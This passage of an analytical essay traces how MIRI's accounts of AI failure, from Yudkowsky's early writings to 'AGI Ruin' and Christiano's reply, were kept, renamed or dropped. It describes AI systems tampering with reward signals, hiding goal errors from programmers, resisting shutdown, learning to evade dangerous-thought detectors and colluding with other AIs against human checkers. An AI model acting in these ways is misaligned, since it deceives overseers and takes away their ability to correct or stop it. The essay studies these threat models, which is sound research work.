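Experts did badly too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges did. If each range had independently had that chance, all seven would have missed only once in 128 (2⁷) attempts on average.

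In the 2006 draft of the biases chapter, Yudkowsky quoted his old prediction that there was a 90% chance someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most probably in 2018. He called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

He distinguished an expert's confidence from a probability calculated from statistics or a precise, well-confirmed model. A lottery company can trust a calculated chance of one in 100 million. But he guessed that when an expert says "a million to one" without such support, the real odds are closer to twenty to one.

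By this standard, people who are nearly certain that AI is safe and people who are nearly certain that it will kill everyone are both overconfident. Yudkowsky wrote that neither the statistics nor the model exists for AI. He and Soares nevertheless claimed in 2025 that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They could answer that an outcome may be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, as with the drive to the airport. But they would then need good reason to think that nearly all the goals such an AI might have would lead to extinction.

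### Bystander apathy

In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky called cognitive biases "settled science" and said that one need only quote the literature. He had more support for some biases than for others. For overconfidence, he could cite a review of 34 experiments by 23 researchers. For bystander apathy, he relied mainly on a series of experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, and later research has considerably narrowed the conclusions they support.

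In one experiment, smoke came into a room from under a door. Subjects who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When three subjects sat together, someone reported it 38% of the time. A subject who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. People in a group may leave the problem to the others, or may see that the others look calm and decide nothing is wrong.

In another experiment, a student seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Yudkowsky wrote that a single bystander helped 85% of the time and five bystanders 31% of the time, and he took the experiments to show that groups are less likely to act collectively as well as individually. But each session of the seizure experiment had only one real subject, who heard the other people as recorded voices. The 31% is therefore one person's chance of helping when they believe that four others can hear. If five real people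 each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would help is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%,

almost the same as for someone alone. The smoke experiment does support the collective claim. If the three subjects had acted independently, each with the 75% chance of someone alone, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time.

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) pointed out that half a century of research had mostly measured how likely each bystander was to help, while victims need to know whether *anyone* will. They studied security camera recordings of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten cases, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The recordings came from areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders had probably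 been drinking, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to help. A 2025 review, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, reports that larger groups are better at calming a conflict.

Yudkowsky used the bystander effect to answer people who asked why, if a risk was real, so few others were doing anything about it. He suggested that perhaps everyone was looking around to see if anyone else was worried. The camera studies of street fights are weak evidence against this explanation, because people can easily recognize a fight. A possible danger from future AI is more like the smoke in the bystander experiments, since people aren't sure whether it is an emergency and may look to others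 to find out.

The explanation works less well for people who have already raised the alarm, because they aren't waiting for someone else to notice the danger. Ethics Unwrapped notes that many leading figures in the AI industry signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium, but were racing ahead soon afterwards. The site explains their behaviour mainly by money, glory and optimism, and quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought the strongest motive was the fear of missing out.

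### Accusing other people of bias

Yudkowsky put confirmation bias before overconfidence in the chapter to warn people about misusing the rest of the list. In a 1960 experiment on confirmation bias, Peter Wason told his subjects that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by testing other triplets. Most tested only triplets that fit their own guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "numbers increasing by two". The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21% found it.

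People also judge evidence more harshly when they dislike it. Taber and Lodge (2000) gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and those who knew more about politics were more biased because they had more counterarguments available. Yudkowsky concluded that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds if they look for biases only in their opponents. He advised people to refute an opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology, which he thought didn't matter if there were no errors.

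*A Primer on Risks from AI* claimed that history has many examples of a slight advance enabling one group to dominate others. In a comment on the primer, John Maxwell applied this part of the list to people who expect AI to overpower humanity. He answered that less advanced groups had also resisted quite successfully, and warned against "positive bias", the habit of looking only for examples that fit. This is a fair use of Wason's result, because Maxwell identified what kind of evidence was missing and where to look for it. His counterexamples weaken the claim about slight advances, but they are much less informative about a very large difference in intelligence.

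Ethics Unwrapped used the list in the way Yudkowsky had warned against, though to support his conclusions. The site said it could not judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but agreed that psychological biases were driving AI developers "recklessly forward". Money and optimism may well explain why the developers keep going, but whether they are reckless depends on how dangerous the technology is, which the site had declined to judge.

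## What later MIRI lists kept, renamed and dropped

The Singularity Institute went on publishing accounts of how AI could fail, both before and after it became MIRI in 2013. A reader can follow the early items through six later texts:

- Muehlhauser and Helm argued in 2012 that a powerful machine enforcing almost any known moral theory would produce a world nobody wants.
- Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out mathematical problems to work on before anyone builds a superintelligence, in an agenda that MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced under an earlier title.
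- Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed eight research topics for machines that learn from data.
- Arbital, the online encyclopedia, gave several of the early failures pages of their own.
- Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone.
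- Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case for general readers in their 2025 book, which has a long online supplement.

The item numbers below refer to the 2022 list and follow MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version from May 2025 with a shorter closing part.

| Early item | First statement | Later form | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropomorphism | 2001 book | 2014 agenda, p. 1; item 33 | Kept |
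| Wireheading | 2001 book | 2016 agenda, section 2.4; items 18 and 19 | Renamed |
| Subgoal stomp | 2001 book | Instrumental convergence; item 16 | Split |
| Concealed error | 2008, comment on *Magical Categories* | 2016 agenda, p. 4; items 13, 17 and 31 | Kept |
| Context change | 2008 chapter | Arbital's "context disaster"; items 10 to 15 | Split |
| Philosophical failure | 2008 chapter | 2014 agenda, section 4; no item of its own | Renamed, then dropped |
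| Complexity of value | 2007 blog posts | 2012 chapter, pp. 11–13; item 24 | Kept, in a smaller role |
| CEV | 2004 paper | 2012 chapter, p. 14; item 24 | Reversed |
| Goal stability under self-modification | 2001 book | 2014 agenda, section 2.4; no item of its own | Renamed, then dropped |
| Simple proposals | 2007 and 2008 blog posts | 2012 chapter, pp. 6–10; items 5 to 7 and 34 to 36 | Kept, with new targets |
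| Evaluator bias | 2008 chapter | 2012 chapter, pp. 3–4; closing part of the 2022 list | Mostly dropped |

Some of these matches are matters of judgement, above all for subgoal stomp, a name that the later lists don't use.

### From choosing a goal to installing one

Muehlhauser and Helm asked readers to imagine a genie that will come back in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles they give it, to the letter and throughout the universe. They called it the Golem Genie and considered what it would do with several moral theories. A machine that minimises suffering might painlessly kill everyone. People's present desires contradict each other and often conflict with those of other people, so a machine that satisfies human desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

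In these examples the machine always does what its instructions require, and the hard part is finding the right instructions. Muehlhauser and Helm thought people would struggle to find them. They cited an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

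Two years later, Soares and Fallenstein treated the choice of goals as one of three challenges. The others were building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, and making it cooperate when its programmers want to correct it. They gave the most space to reliable pursuit because they thought it offered the most questions people could already work on. They also wrote that an AI that works out what its builders intended may not act on it, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to hate contraceptives.

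In 2022 Yudkowsky used the same biology for a more specific claim about training. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on a *loss function*, a formula that measures its errors. Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that even very hard training on exactly the right formula doesn't make that formula the network's goal. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to spread their genes, but people want many other things. He adds in item 17 that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen goal into a network or for checking that it is there.

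The emphasis in MIRI's publications moved from choosing the right goal to getting any intended goal into the machine. For Yudkowsky, this was partly a return to his view in 2004, when he ranked choosing a goal below designing a framework to hold it.

Later writing treats subgoal stomp as two problems. The first is the harm an AI does while pursuing useful subgoals such as acquiring resources, which later writers discuss as instrumental convergence. The second is a means becoming an end. In item 16, this happens during training, without the builders promoting a subgoal by mistake, much as humans evolved to want food and sex for their own sake.

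Yudkowsky also asked for much less than before. In MIRI's version of the list, he says he would accept an AGI that carries out one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If anybody survives, he counts the problem as solved. Questions about which values an AI should have hardly matter by this standard, so the list has no item for philosophical failure.

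The 2022 test does not cover the danger of a few people having total control over a superintelligence. Bostrom stressed this danger in 2002, and Soares and Fallenstein repeated it in 2014, when they warned of the moral hazard of such control. An AI that perfectly obeyed a handful of tyrants would pass the test because it would leave survivors. Yudkowsky mentions the subject only to complain about AI developers, whom he compares to bridge builders who worry about who will own the bridge and its pot of gold instead of how strong the steel has to be.

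### Wireheading and the false sandwich

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm had set wireheading aside. They thought a machine that only maximises its reward might hijack the reward, but might also never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. Soares and Fallenstein were more worried, because they thought a very capable agent of this kind would look for ways to seize its reward channel. If its programmers punished it for trying, it would learn to keep them happy until they could no longer stop it.

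Taylor and colleagues turned this into a technical problem, which they called *generalizable environmental goals*. Suppose people want a machine to put a sandwich in a room. They reward it when a camera detects a sandwich, a scale shows the right weight and a person presses a button. The machine could get the same reward by showing the camera a printed picture, putting a rock on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

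Their suggestion was to define success by the state of the world as the machine understands it. Let G be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich, and let φ be a function that reduces any state to a short list of important features. The machine scores a state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

so a state scores higher the closer its features are to those of G. If φ keeps the features that help to predict future observations, it should separate a real sandwich from a picture, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

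It might not separate a real sandwich from a perfect virtual reality that the machine builds and connects to its own sensors, since nothing the machine does afterwards would reveal the difference. Taylor and colleagues proposed also using the past, because just before the machine enters the virtual world, it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich. If φ may change only slightly from one moment to the next, the state after entry must also look different from a real sandwich. In an invented example, if the last moment before entry is 10 units away from a real sandwich and φ can move by at most 2 units per step, the first moment inside is at least 8 units away.

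The same arithmetic shows a weakness. After five steps, φ could have moved the whole 10 units, so a machine that entered its virtual world gradually might close the gap. The agenda presented the idea only as worth exploring.

By 2022 Yudkowsky regarded the problem as fatal to the usual ways of training AI. In items 18 and 19 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he argues that a reward signal is poor evidence of what an AI did, because the AI can get the same signal by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. Item 20 adds that people who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns which mistakes earn high scores. These arguments apply to any training that relies on human approval, including Hibbard's 2004 scheme.

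### Tests before and after the AI becomes dangerous

Arbital's *Context disaster* explains context change with two barrels. If all draws from Barrel A are independent and come from the same distribution, early draws support statistical conclusions about later ones. They support conclusions about Barrel B only if the barrels are similar. Developers can test an AI while it is too weak to resist them, but they need to know how it will behave when it is stronger.

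Soares and Fallenstein used a real example to show what a test environment can leave out. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

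The 2016 agenda proposed research on machines that could detect such gaps themselves. Taylor and colleagues retold the dubious tank story with Soviet tanks photographed in sunshine and American ones under cloud. A better learner would consider both explanations, brightness and type of tank, and ask a person to label an American tank photographed on a sunny day. That single label would rule out brightness. But Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the Soviets might disguise their tanks once they knew about the machine, and then the old examples would no longer represent the new ones.

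The 2022 list breaks context change into several problems. Developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones (item 10). A more intelligent AI has new options and perhaps new ways of thinking (item 12). It may have a real chance to overthrow its makers only once it is dangerous (item 14). Several safeguards may fail together if its abilities grow quickly (item 15).

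Testing is even harder if the AI hides mistakes in its goal. Taylor and colleagues argued that an AI has a reason to do this if it knows its goal contains a mistake and knows its programmers would fix it. They credited this idea to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's 2014 book, although the AI in the chapter's smiley-face example doesn't have to hide anything.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed training a system to produce a report along with each action. For example, a system that writes stories would also list the works it had copied from, and would be rewarded for an informative list even when the list exposed plagiarism. Nobody knew what such a report should contain in general, because the overseers might not have thought of the offence it needed to reveal.

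In item 13 Yudkowsky uses deception to estimate how many problems testing can miss. If we know nothing about the order in which problems will appear, we might guess that deception comes somewhere in the middle, so about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive people. The estimate depends entirely on that guess, since most problems would come after deception if it appeared early, and testers would have more time than he feared if it appeared very late.

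### CEV and the limited AI

Muehlhauser and Helm ended by recommending an approach like CEV. They hoped that extrapolation would make people's values simpler and more consistent, and would allow moral progress to continue after the AI took over. They also listed open questions, including whose values to extrapolate and how.

The 2014 agenda put extrapolation last and described it as still mostly philosophy. None of the eight topics from 2016 concerned it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) groups the first three topics under the aim of making AI safer by reducing its autonomy. They deal with systems that act on what their users want in the short term and leave long-term decisions to people.

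Arbital's *AI alignment* sets out an explicit choice between an *autonomous AGI*, which neither needs nor accepts further direction, and a *task-directed AGI*, which pursues limited goals that its user sets one after another. It describes the autonomous kind as the hardest Friendly AI to build but the one with "the least moral hazard", because nobody remains in charge of it and so nobody can misuse it. Arbital suggested a task-directed AGI for the first project and CEV for the second.

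In item 24 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky rejects both CEV and the limited AI. He rejects CEV because he thinks human values are too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt, and this is now the main use of the old claim about complexity. The limited AI would be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off even though it doesn't fully share their values. He considers this less hopeless than CEV but still unworkable. He compares it to training a machine on arithmetic until it learns the general rules, and then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The training may hold for familiar problems and fail on new ones.

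He still assumes that the first AGI would have a limited task. In item 6 the task must be big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for training AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it only to show the scale. The requirement rules out many modest proposals, because an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop other developers from building a stronger one.

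### The end of confidence in self-correction

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would help repair its own mistakes, and in 2004 he still considered stable goals the easiest part of the problem in theory. Muehlhauser and Helm later asked how confident anyone could be that a machine would keep its values.

Soares and Fallenstein renamed the question *Vingean reflection*, after Vernor Vinge. An AI that designs a successor more intelligent than itself can't check every action the successor will take, because an AI able to work out all those actions would be just as intelligent as the successor. The first AI has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

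A very cautious AI might want a proof:

1. The AI builds a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true.
2. The successor reasons with the same formal system as the AI.
3. The AI therefore has to prove that its own system never proves anything false.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove even its own consistency.

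Such an AI can't approve a successor that reasons as it does. The agenda called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, and reported partial solutions. Hibbard had used Gödel's theorem to object to CEV in 2005, so his worry was closer to a real research problem than it may have seemed. The obstacle affects one natural way of proving that a successor is safe, but other ways may still be possible.

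MIRI later began to regard stable goals as part of the problem, since an AI would protect a mistaken goal as well as a correct one. Letting the AI be uncertain about morality does not solve this, because the AI would still resist changes to its method of resolving the uncertainty, even if that method was wrong.

Researchers studied a small version called the *shutdown problem*. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for fetching coffee and 0 if people press its shutdown button first. It then has a reason to stop them from pressing the button. If it gets 15 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the button itself. A method called *utility indifference* sets the value of being switched off equal to whatever the AI would have gained by continuing, here 10. The AI then has no reason to press the button or to stop people from pressing it. But it also has no reason to repair a loose wire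 in the button, unlike the AI described in 2001, which would restore its own safeguards.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called the method a partial solution, a less confident view than the one from 2001. In item 23 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an AI that lets people shut it down. The 2022 list has no item on goal stability, perhaps because keeping a goal stable is useful only to builders who can first install the right one.

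Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. In his view, people don't have the time or the chances to fail safely that they would need to find those ideas themselves.

### Opaque networks and other additions

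The clearest addition is the opacity of trained networks. In 2001, Friendly AI researchers expected programmers to write an AI's goal system, which the programmers could then at least read. By 2016, Taylor and colleagues described neural networks as powerful but opaque, and reviewed methods for seeing inside them. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave the subject nine items in his list. He wrote that nobody knows what the enormous tables of numbers inside such a network are doing, and that a picture of where the network directs its attention doesn't show whether it is planning to kill us.

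This is related to his 2008 definition of technical failure and his earlier comparison of AI researchers to alchemists. The 2025 book returns to the comparison in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". However, programmers can reread code they have misunderstood, but they can't do the same with a trained network, because nobody wrote its contents in a form that people can read.

Better tools would not automatically solve this. Training a network to stop having thoughts that a detector marks as dangerous partly teaches it to have better thoughts and partly teaches it to have thoughts the detector can't find (item 27). Suppose 100 out of 1,000 networks have dangerous plans, and a detector catches 90 of them with no false alarms. If developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 networks are dangerous. If they instead train the 90 until the detector finds nothing, and a third of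 them only learn to hide their plans, 40 of the 1,000 networks are dangerous and the detector misses all 40.

Opacity also changed the argument against anthropomorphism. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein still argued from an AI's lack of an evolutionary history, but that argument is less convincing for a network trained on human writing. In item 33, Yudkowsky argues instead from what is inside the network, which he calls "utterly alien", however human its words may sound. He presents this as very likely but can't show it, since he also says that nobody can read the network's thoughts.

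Another addition concerns groups of AIs, such as one AI checking another's designs. In item 35's example, the designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. If each can verify how the other reasons, the designer can promise half the universe to any checker that approves its plan. Humans can't join the bargain, because they can't verify such promises.

Several other items look new but have precedents in earlier writing. The demand to get alignment right on "the first critical try" (item 3) repeats the 2001 rule that a first version must contain no unrecoverable error. Item 22, that intelligence has a simple core and good values do not, resembles Arbital's explanation of why learning carries over to new subjects better than ethics does. Item 34 predicts that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, which answers Hanson's hope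 that robots would keep a law that protects people.

### Simple proposals and the people who judge them

Later lists still included replies to quick solutions, but the solutions changed. Muehlhauser and Helm still replied to the idea of giving an AI moral rules, largely with objections that others had made to Asimov's laws. They added that an AI could escape a rule in its code by building another machine without that rule. In 2022 Yudkowsky replied to people who wanted to use only weak AIs, train AIs to imitate humans, or keep AIs in a box.

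Later lists mostly dropped the biases of 2008. Muehlhauser and Helm used the affect heuristic to explain why people expect intelligent machines to be good. They also criticised the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who had suggested that machines might be more moral than people. Hall cited as partial evidence that criminals tend to have lower IQs, but a correlation among humans is weak evidence about a machine with a different kind of mind.

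The last part of the 2022 list is about incentives. Yudkowsky claims that AI developers put less effort into finding flaws in their plans than engineers do for an ordinary bridge. He thinks safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because success brings publications and funding. This problem calls for a different remedy than bias does. Someone with a bias may do better after learning about it, but a researcher whose funding depends on quick results would need another source of funding.

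### Christiano's response

Christiano replied to the list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity. He also thought catastrophically dangerous systems might arrive soon without clear warning, and that the world might respond badly even if people agreed about the danger.

Christiano objected most to the argument about the first critical try. He argued that even if people get only one attempt with an AI that could kill everyone, they can fail many times with weaker ones and learn from those failures. Yudkowsky had granted in item 3 that weaker systems provide information, so they disagree about how much of it would still apply to a stronger AI. Christiano also doubted that one AI would have to perform some enormous act to prevent others from doing harm. And he thought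 Yudkowsky moved too easily from "nobody has shown that this method works" to "nobody can solve the problem in time".

Christiano answered the argument from evolution by saying that breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Nobody was trying to make humans care about their genes, whereas developers deliberately choose what to train for. He expected that humans carefully bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least within the current range of human abilities.

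This weakens item 16, because natural selection no longer looks like the only precedent, but the worry about concealment remains. Breeders select animals by their behaviour, and a dog doesn't know what the breeder is looking for. An AI that understood the selection process could behave well in order to pass. Training would still favour real friendliness if the network could learn it more easily than a good imitation, but neither comparison shows which is easier.

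### Did the argument change?

Some critics believe that MIRI changed its argument after its predictions failed. They say MIRI used to warn that people couldn't get a machine to understand what they value, and that once language models understood this fairly well, MIRI began to stress the problem of making a machine care about it. Barnett's version of the charge, the most careful one, is about specifying values. Yudkowsky replied in his 2024 note that the problem had always been what a superintelligence wants.

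The texts support MIRI on the central claim. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI might know what its builders meant and do something else. The contraceptive example of 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, illustrates the same point. Item 21 adds the claim that training corrects wrong beliefs more reliably than wrong goals.

The critics are right about the supporting arguments. The Golem Genie recognises only exact specifications, and Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superintelligent machine to pursue its goals without human common sense. They concluded that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible, if not impossible, to specify people's intentions fully for a machine, even for simple tasks. They had already turned to learning instead, but warned that producing examples of everything people value would be about as hard as describing it directly.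 A reader of these texts would reasonably have expected developers to have more trouble getting a machine to follow ordinary instructions than they have had.

How much this should reassure anyone depends on what the pessimists expected. Suppose an optimist had given a 95% chance that language models would mostly follow instructions sensibly, and a pessimist 60%. When the models do so, someone who began with even odds between the two should raise their probability that the optimist is right to 95 / (95 + 60), or about 61%. If the pessimist had also said 95%, the odds should stay even.

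Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is close to the second case, because its AI behaves well as long as it is weak. The 2012 chapter is closer to the first. Items 12 to 14 of the 2022 list also allow for good behaviour from weaker systems, so the good behaviour of today's models doesn't refute the list, but it can't do much to confirm it either.
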